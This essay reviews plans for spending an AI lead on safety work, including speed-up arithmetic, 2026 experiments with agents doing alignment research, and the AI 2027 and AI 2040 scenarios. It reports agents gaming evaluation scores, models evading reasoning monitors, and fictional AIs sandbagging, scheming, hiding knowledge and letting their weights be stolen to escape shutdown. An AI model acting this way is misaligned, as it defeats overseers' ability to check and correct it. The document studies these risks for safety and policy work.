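How much to keep back is a matter of judgement, because each additional month of pause makes the handoff safer and the period after it more dangerous. In a comment on another essay, *Types of handoff to AIs*, one of the two authors argues that giving up control may well be right even when there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives would be worse. That essay distinguishes trust from authority, since people might be sure that an AI won't lie to them or disobey them and still have good reason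 not to put it in charge.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to do this deliberately. They predict that companies will build more capable systems too quickly but be slow to hand over formally, because they want to keep people involved. People would then lose track of what the systems were doing, and the handoff would happen without anyone having decided on it or prepared for it.

### Ways for the race to end

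After the handoff, the leader's systems still need some way to prevent a rival from building a misaligned superintelligence. In the best case, the leader finds an alignment method that takes few extra resources to use and shares it for free. Rivals would then adopt it, and many developers would have aligned systems. But if the safety tax stays high, rivals that are racing hard will ignore the method, even if it is free.

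A leader could also stay ahead until its rivals no longer matter. This is also harder with a high safety tax, which careless rivals avoid. The leader might instead ask governments to make every developer use the expensive method, or to stop the others from building such systems. The second kind of rule would give the leader a monopoly, and outsiders would find it difficult to know whether the company was asking for it out of caution. The roadmap also considers coercive ways of stopping rivals.

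A company that doesn't trust its own systems could also drop out of the race, which Greenblatt and Larsen call self-immolation. It could put all its people and computing power into safety research and give the results to whoever was going to carry out a handoff. Stopping would also be an expensive and therefore believable signal to governments that the danger was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen point out that a company might object that its rivals would never use its methods properly, and that this is a convenient belief for it to hold. They think it quite plausible that stopping will seem obviously right in hindsight, but very unlikely that a chief executive would agree to it.

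Finally, the company could use its systems to improve human minds or to develop whole brain emulation, so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap suggests, with very low confidence, that emulation could arrive three to five years after AI systems become quite powerful, given an effort that might cost trillions of dollars. A company with a lead of less than a year would have almost no chance of finishing in time.

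### How much work fits into a few months

A plan that depends on AI labour can get more than four months of work done in four months. How much more depends mostly on how much of the work is still done at human speed. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates from the roadmap.

Suppose a company has a six-month lead and reserves two months for after the handoff, leaving four for safety work before it. AI systems do 80% of that work thirty times faster than people would. The other 20% takes as long as before, because people must read the results, decide what they believe, or wait for something that can't be hurried. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the part that isn't sped up and a little under 3 days for the rest. The overall speed-up is about 4.4, so the four months yield about eighteen months of work.

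In general, if a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and AI makes the rest *a* times faster, the speed-up is 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*). With *a* fixed at 30:

| Share at human speed | Overall speed-up | Work done in four months | Time needed for ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 120 months | 4 months |
| 5% | 12.2 | 49 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 7.7 | 31 months | 16 months |
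| 20% | 4.4 | 18 months | 27 months |
| 40% | 2.4 | 10 months | 50 months |

Making the AI faster would add little, because the work still done at human speed limits the total. If the systems worked sixty times faster than people instead of thirty, with 20% of the work still at human speed, the four months would yield about nineteen months of work instead of eighteen. Even infinitely fast systems would yield only twenty. Halving the human share, with the AI still thirty times faster, would yield thirty-one. The same limit applies to Bostrom's emulations. If just 1% of their work had to wait for something at ordinary speed, they would get through about fifty years of thinking instead of fifty thousand.

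The last column is what matters to a company deciding whether its lead is long enough. If the safety work would take humans ten years and a fifth of it can't be sped up, the company needs more than two years, which would require Plan B or better. If only a twentieth can't be sped up, ten months might be enough. So people who agree about how hard alignment is can still disagree about whether a company's lead is useful.

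The calculation assumes that people and AI systems take turns working. If they can work at the same time, the work takes slightly less time, though the human part still sets the limit. The calculation also assumes that an hour of AI work is as good as an hour of human work, which experiments on AI systems doing safety research can help to test.

Much of the human share of the work is oversight, and a handoff speeds up the work by removing that oversight. In the example, if the systems ran thirty times faster without waiting for people, the two months kept back would yield sixty months of work, compared with eighteen months from the four-month pause. Some researchers want to hand off early for this reason. The speedup would also make a mistake very serious, because the company would be getting sixty months of work from systems that might be working against it.

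A sympathetic commentator on Greenblatt's essays has put figures on this argument. Suppose that a rival is three months from explosive progress, and that managing the danger would take people between 25 and 125 years. The leader then needs to work 100 to 500 times faster than people do. AI systems might manage this if they thought fifty times faster, worked around the clock and ran in much larger numbers than any human staff. But the commentator guessed that systems working under careful human supervision might give a speed-up of ten rather than a hundred. This is consistent with the formula, under which a speed-up of 100 is impossible if even 1% of the work stays at human speed. On these assumptions, the leader would have to give up most of its oversight to finish in time.

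The commentator also admitted that the figure of 100 to 500 wasn't derived from anything, and that the true one might be only ten. In that case supervised systems might finish the work, and the company could keep its oversight. Another objection to an early handoff is that it could bring a disaster forward by some months, during which a rival might have stumbled or governments might have acted. The argument for it also assumes that larger models are more likely to scheme, so it is safer to stop at a smaller one. That assumption may be wrong if larger models need less of the flawed training that teaches bad habits.

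According to the same commentator, a company can also wait too long. If its present systems can't finish the work in the time that remains, it must build stronger ones. Building them uses up more of the lead, which leaves even less time and requires systems that are stronger still.

### The case for years

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues for a verified deal between the United States and China. It would forbid rapid bursts of progress by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. The slowdown could continue if the safety work wasn't finished by then.

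Unlike a company spending a lead, the deal would gain time while deliberately keeping any one project from getting far ahead. Operators of the data centres that train the most advanced systems would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. Researchers everywhere could then check each other's work, but a leader that joined would have to give up the secrets its lead partly depended on. A government can't fully pursue both policies at once, though it could build a lead first and then offer to give it up as part of the deal.

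The extra years would mostly help with work that can't be hurried. In a forum reply to a critic, the *AI 2040* team agreed that making AI systems good at philosophical questions might be very difficult and might not happen by default. In the scenario, many people work for many years with AIs of roughly human ability, and the team hopes these people will solve the problem. A company with four months can run more copies of its AI, but it can't give a field of researchers several years to change their minds.

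Others would set no time limit. One proposed international agreement would prevent the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. Its supporters accept that this would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and surrendering the American lead, but they think the risks of racing are greater. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about current techniques is also a reason for an open-ended wait.

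Carlsmith's position is between these. He shares Greenblatt and Larsen's hope for automated alignment research but stresses that how much time there is matters even if AI systems do all of that research. He also thinks that anyone who admits humanity might need a long slowdown to survive, but rules one out, is in effect planning for humanity to die in that case. He wants governments to start now on building the ability to slow down, and to decide whether to use it when there is better evidence about the danger.

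He is more doubtful than Kokotajlo that a long slowdown would turn out well. Besides concentrating power, it could give ground to authoritarian countries and allow unused progress to pile up, which would then reach a world that hadn't adapted to it. A ban strict enough to stop dangerous development might also stop the alignment research that was the reason for it, because much of that research requires advanced AI systems. He therefore disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to drop technical work and work almost entirely on slowing AI down.

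He prefers safety standards at every new level of capability, while the roadmap saves most of the lead for one pause near the end. The difference is largely about how much lead a company has. A company with a six-month lead that stops for a month at each of five levels will have little left when its systems are most dangerous and most helpful. With a lead of several years, or with rivals who have to stop at the same levels, it could pause at each level and still save time for a long one near the end. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves say that a company with a larger lead should start pausing earlier.

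### Guesses about the chance of success

The value of a lead depends on how much each month or year of delay raises the chance of a good outcome. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover under five plans range from 7% for Plan A to 75% for Plan E. Plan A's ten years of delay don't account for the whole 68-percentage-point difference, because the plans differ in much more than time. A world that can agree on ten years of delay would probably also spend more on safety and be stricter about what it allowed. A careless company that had ten years but didn't use them for safety work would not bring the risk anywhere near 7%.

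For a company with a six-month lead, what matters is how much a six-month delay would help compared with no delay, with everything else the same. A short pause could be extremely valuable if most of the benefit comes early, because there are simple checks that a racing company would skip. If there is almost no benefit until researchers have had several years, the company could use up its whole lead and change very little. The two ends of Greenblatt's range are not enough to determine how much of the benefit comes in the first six months.

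Larsen similarly wrote in a forum discussion that what matters is how the likelihood of success at alignment changes with the number of years of lead spent. He said that he and his colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers whose views on the question they most respected. They do not appear to have published the results. The results would be more useful than a single figure for each plan, because each respondent would be judging the effect of time directly.

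The choice of people would still affect the answer. Most researchers who have thought hard about this question already believed the danger was serious, and the ones the organizers respect may be those who reason as the organizers do. The published estimates have a related weakness. Greenblatt wrote the five plans and co-wrote both the roadmap and the essay on deferring to AI systems, so their agreement counts as roughly one opinion rather than three.

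An average could also hide a deep division. Another participant in the same discussion thought that people who favour a slow, controlled approach usually expect things to go fairly well if humanity makes a reasonable effort, while sceptics expect failure by default. Suppose half of respondents put the chance of success at 80% with two years of delay and 90% with ten, while the other half say 5% and 10%. The averages are about 43% and 50%, which almost none of them believe. The first group would be happy with a two-year lead, while the second would think two years nearly worthless and ten not much better.

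People can also get used to frightening numbers. One safety researcher, looking back at a talk, wrote that a 10–20% risk of catastrophe had come to feel low to him, partly because his own estimate used to be much higher. He had also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were far more pessimistic, so he was in the habit of defending plans as more likely to work than others thought. He noticed the mistake mostly by talking to two colleagues, one of them Greenblatt. Nobody has yet tried to align a system of this kind, so these researchers can't compare their predictions with what happened, as forecasters in other fields can, and have only each other's opinions to correct them.

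## Experiments on AI systems doing safety research

A company that pauses for four months as the roadmap suggests is relying on AI systems to do most of its safety work. In 2026, several research groups tested parts of that assumption by giving research problems to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and measuring how far the agents got.

### Fixing ten known failures

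In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would remove one fault at a time from a small, openly available model. Four of the ten faults concerned honesty: agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), lying, making claims that a source doesn't support, and concealing uncertainty. The other six were complying with harmful requests disguised by tricks (jailbreaks), obeying instructions planted in a document, revealing personal information, seeking power, showing social bias, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking).

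Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results. They could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's result before training and a perfect result. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, though its ordinary average would be 53%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics,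 general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they reduced almost all the faults.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best of those proposals at only 20%.

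Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, so they couldn't improve it, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. The experiment shows that agents can search through methods cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips. The same money would pay for about six and a half hours of one researcher's time.

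Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. The share of this kind of work that stays at human speed could be quite small, though people chose the faults and built the benchmarks before the runs began.

Another test resembles the roadmap more closely because a weaker model worked on a stronger one, though the two were nearly equal in general ability. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet had optimized directly for that audit, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten faults.

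### Whether the methods carry over

A company in a pause needs methods that work on its most advanced system, and the evidence on this is mixed. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

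Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after about 800 combined hours of work that cost roughly $18,000. They had developed their methods on a dataset about which of two chat replies is better. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that, on other tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but only 0.47 for computer code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had set it up badly, but they also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

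The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Chen and colleagues later took more precautions, including a second AI system that read each method's code before it ran. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

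These experiments don't measure how much faster safety research goes with AI help. That would require knowing how long people need to reach the same result. The two researchers who reached 0.23 spent a week adjusting old methods, and they might have reached 0.97 in a month, in several years or never. The thirtyfold speed-up in the earlier example is still an assumption.

### Research without a score

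In the experiments so far, agents could use a numerical score to tell whether they were improving. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the researchers who wrote those papers were asked to grade what the agents produced. The roadmap suggests a similar test, in which an AI tries to rediscover unpublished results.

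One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which bears on alignment. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and chips for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with no human help on the engineering. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

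The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave them up when the results were weak, and never started again from scratch. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal could exist, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

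Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. More capable models may do better, and the pause in the roadmap would use systems well beyond Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 was not at that level either, since Anthropic judged it was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

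A larger test from October 2026 used a different design but points to a similar conclusion. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, each in a direction supplied by the original author. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), none of the 135 resulting papers passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the first stage, on research integrity, which included whether a paper's numbers could be traced to recorded results. The standard was strict, since one failed criterion was enough to fail a stage. The judge was an AI model.

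Human ideas did not help the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role in thinking up new benchmarks. These findings are compatible because agents may need little guidance once they have a good target to optimize, while people are still better at choosing the target. Wen and colleagues similarly predict that the bottleneck in alignment research will move from trying out ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

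### Work that people cannot check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this matters so much for safety. Some tasks have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs. Others have no exact criteria, but people can judge them reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult tasks are those in which human judgement is systematically wrong, so a bad answer can look convincing. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many of these tasks.

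One problem in safety research is deciding what a test means. Researchers can measure how often a model lies in a benchmark, but they can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to judge whether the benchmark result is evidence of how the system would behave in that situation. Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem, because developers can usually measure the ability they want.

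Evidence from several studies is hard to combine when the studies may share assumptions. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new system is scheming. It has ten studies, each with a result that is three times as likely if the system isn't scheming than if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and so provide no more evidence than one study, the chance is still 1 in 4. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so studies written by them may well share such assumptions, and the company may not know which ones.

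Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also produce a lot of work quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers could not review their agents' work as fast as the agents produced it. The paper leaves open how much of the review the agents could reliably do themselves.

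Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that trial and error could safely correct such mistakes. A leader could therefore end its pause with good fixes for every failure it knew how to measure, but no better reason to think its system wasn't scheming. More agents would not help much with that. Even so, the leader might be more confident than before.

Even measurable work may go more slowly on advanced systems. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. In a two-day search, an agent can make dozens of half-hour attempts on one chip, but only one two-day attempt. More chips would allow more attempts at once, but the agent would still have to wait two days to learn from each round.

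Some researchers are more hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. But according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks it is much easier to build a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research. If that works, the model could take over the difficult judgements. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems without a score.

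Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers would first have to train agents on judgements that people can't grade. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. They could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people get right more often. Neither method is ready. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of today's honesty tests will be no better at recognizing honesty than the tests are.

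### Agents that hide their aims

The agents in these experiments sometimes cheated, but as far as anyone knows they were not trying to make safety research fail. Chen and colleagues say their agents made little effort to avoid detection. A scheming AI might do excellent work on sycophancy and privacy while secretly doing poor work on research that could expose it, and its success on the ten faults would not reveal this. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no significant cheating, but a paper that is bad because of poor judgement looks much like one that is bad on purpose.

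So far, the main defence is to read the reasoning that agents write down as they work. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating in Chen and colleagues' study, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warned that future models might not. OpenAI has since reported that models of its GPT-6 Astra class could evade this kind of monitoring, though mostly in tests that instructed them to. In a document quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly performed worse than it could, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

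The same difficulty affects the models that agents are trying to fix. The deception benchmarks test whether a model says something false under pressure, not whether it is scheming. Audits can also miss less subtle problems. After examining cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour.

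Bowkis and colleagues propose having one AI hide errors in a collection of safety research papers while a team of reviewers, with AI help, tries to find them. This would measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of sabotage that today's systems can produce on request, but a more capable system acting for its own reasons might choose other kinds.

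## Scenarios and war games in which a leader slows down

A company that found signs of sabotage by its best AI system would have to decide, on incomplete evidence and probably in a hurry, whether to give up some of its lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast that follows such a decision month by month. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether the leading company should slow down.

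When they published it in April 2025, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, though their middle estimates were somewhat later. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The argument about slowing down depends very little on the date.

### A lead of two months

The leader in the story is OpenBrain, an invented American company, and the follower is DeepCent, an invented Chinese one. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and by August the gap is two months. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%.

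DeepCent is two months behind in the sense that its position in August is roughly where OpenBrain was in June. AI systems made OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times faster in June and twenty-five times faster by August. If that speed rose steadily and DeepCent's stayed at ten times, DeepCent would need about three and a half months to cover the same ground. A lead can therefore be longer than it looks when the follower has weaker AI systems.

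In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Its copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also scheming, and it plans to design a successor that serves it rather than the company.

The safety team finds two signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its results on some alignment tasks improve, as though it had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that read a model's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover in copies that have no reason to think about either. But these tools give false alarms, and nobody has caught Agent-4 in the act. The team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to the older Agent-3. The managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

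Then someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide what to do.

### The ending in which the leader races on

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China, now afraid of both American power and its own AI systems, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace that puts a single successor AI in charge of both countries' chips, and in 2030 that successor kills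 nearly everyone with biological weapons.

OpenBrain does not slow down in November, even though its lead is longer than it was at the vote and its rival is asking for a truce. In this story, the President treats the longer lead as proof that the race is going well, whereas supporters of spending a lead on safety work generally assume that a longer lead makes a leader more willing to pause.

### The ending in which the leader slows down

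In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Only two of the ten members would have to vote differently to change the ending. AI 2027 also considers it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no vote.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory through which its copies coordinate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its alignment expertise fivefold. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another. The researchers find that Agent-4 had learned a great deal about how to read the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this knowledge so that it could use it on its successor. This persuades the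 company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

The company then spends October training a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is thinking. It speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, the model the company had in September, so the safety tax is a research pace three and a half times slower. By December, about two months after the vote, DeepCent has caught up. The company had a two-month lead, so DeepCent would have caught up at about the same time if the company had stopped entirely.

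OpenBrain stays in the race because the government gives it a new advantage. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By January 2028 it has trained Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. By February its next system makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. In April OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

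The original lead therefore gave OpenBrain less than it seems to, only enough time to confirm that Agent-4 was scheming and to build a weaker system that it could monitor. OpenBrain built the aligned system after that lead was gone, and finished in time only because the government had taken the other companies' chips. OpenBrain doesn't use any of its second lead to slow down. In April 2028 some of the researchers beg for more time, because AI systems wrote most of the tests and arguments that are supposed to show the new model is safe. The company continues because DeepCent is close behind.

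The slowdown ending of AI 2027 describes what its writers thought would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, so the scenario assumes its success. AI 2027 calls the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic and says it isn't a plan anyone should aim for, though it also says that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like it. Kokotajlo has not come to favor it since. In the 2026 interview he argued that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe, and that loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues.

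### A leader with close rivals at home

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of the story with two main changes. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris, start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 doesn't wait for someone to shut it down. The variant also makes alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent.

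With rivals so close, none of the three companies wants to be the first to slow down. Elaris keeps its models' reasoning in readable English because it values its reputation for reliability, and it keeps falling further behind despite having more computing power. It gives up readable reasoning once it thinks it can do so safely. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9% after one of its models causes four deaths in a hospital, but it can't rule out that its next model has merely become better at hiding its faults. It deploys that model inside the company anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

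Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's security, and when it sees that it may be shut down, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. After government tests find that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the President orders OpenBrain to turn it off. He doesn't know that China already has a copy and has used it to improve its own system. By early November the United States has fallen behind. Calculations of how long a leader can pause before rivals catch up usually treat the lead as known, but in this story the leader's estimate is wrong because the system under suspicion has helped China catch up.

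The government then chooses more carefully than in the original, moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. Elaris devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control. Consolidation can therefore reward the company that behaved better, if the government can tell which one that is.

### Could the leader seize power?

At the end of the original slowdown story, an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls the most powerful AI systems in the world. It lets the 2028 election go ahead fairly and gives both parties the same access to AI advice, but only by choice. The authors leave open what happens later. The committee might hand its power to Congress, or it might purge its dissenters and rule indefinitely.

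The most serious political objection to this strategy is that a lead long enough for the safety work could also be long enough to overpower everyone else. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in a cyberwar. Six months is also within the range Greenblatt gives for a company's safety work.

The story describes several ways to turn such a lead into power. Whoever commanded the AI systems running an army of drones and robots could carry out a coup once that army was stronger than the human one. A president or chief executive could replace subordinates with loyal AI systems and keep the best political advice from opponents. Or a few insiders could train the systems to be secretly loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to successor systems. If the rules said that the AI must obey the chief executive,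 he might be able to order this legally.

Successful safety work could make such a plot easier. In the story, the would-be plotters hold back partly because they fear the AI systems would betray them. A system that reliably does what its operators intend removes that fear, which makes it important whose intentions the system follows.

The authors also reply that if developers can align AI systems to particular people, they can very likely align them to the rule of law, and can test whether military systems would refuse to take part in a coup. Automated researchers could refuse to secretly change their successors' goals. Developers could publish the principles that govern what advice their systems give, share powerful capabilities widely, and allow the most dangerous ones to be used only while many people are watching. On the fictional committee, every member can read every other member's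 conversations with the AI, and nobody can change its instructions without the whole committee's approval. Being able to read an AI's reasoning also helps, because a method that exposes a scheming AI also exposes a hidden loyalty to a person.

These replies depend on the leader accepting limits on its own power when that power is greatest. There is some hope of this because people who distrust each other may want such limits for their own protection. The committee behaves well in 2028 partly because its members disagree and some might go to the press. But a committee of rivals offers more protection than one company whose chief executive can overrule everyone. A leader that has used up its lead also has less of an advantage to abuse, although Greenblatt and Stastny want it to keep part of the lead for after the handoff.

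When the government took over the five trailing companies, it rescued OpenBrain's safety effort but also removed organisations that could have competed with OpenBrain or exposed it.

### A plan without a leader

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the same group's answer to both dangers and, unlike the earlier scenario, is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project said in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it.

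Its verified deal between the two countries would slow research and open it up, so other companies and countries would catch up. Kokotajlo sees this as a benefit because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to command the only armies of AI geniuses. He also wants the public to know which values companies put into their systems, and a secret lead makes that impossible even if the leader uses it carefully.

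Bringing several developers to the same level would normally be dangerous, as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It is tolerable under Plan A only because the deal stops everyone from racing. If the deal collapsed, many near-equal rivals would start racing again, and faster than before, because by Kokotajlo's estimate they would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped.

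For that reason the plan would make the extra computing power easy to destroy. Each side might hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or the two might build them abroad, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Checking compliance looks affordable on Kokotajlo's figures. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres too large to hide, and the monitoring equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new one.

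In *AI 2027*, engineers on both sides also believe that they can verify a deal, but the talks in December 2027 fail because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the equipment to prove that the other is honest. *AI 2040* needs politicians to behave differently. It puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

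Critics replying to the announcement worried about the plan's openness. One argued that researchers could discover a way to train AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. He would restrict the circulation of new ideas, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish theirs. A co-author replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, and others pointed out that the plan also tries to slow research on algorithms. The disagreement is largely about whether progress depends more on chips or on ideas. If it depends mostly on ideas, publishing them might end the slowdown that publication is supposed to support.

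Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to follow. At least at the start, this would mean spending a lead at the national level. His argument relies on the claim that Chinese progress largely follows American progress.

### What stories and games can test

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains why the AI Futures Project writes stories to go with its proposals. It argues that many policies fail when someone tries to describe a plausible sequence of events in which they make the world better. Applied to the slowdown ending, this method shows five things that have to go right. The safety team has to notice the scheming, someone has to make the problem public, the committee has to vote to slow down, the government has to give the leader more computing power without provoking a war, and researchers have to find a working alignment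 method within about three months. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would happen about 17% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, and other sequences could also end well, but a plan with five necessary steps is less likely to succeed than any one of the steps.

A story can't show how likely each step is, because the author decides what happens. In a war game, players make some of those decisions. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It credits the exercises with forcing its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject.

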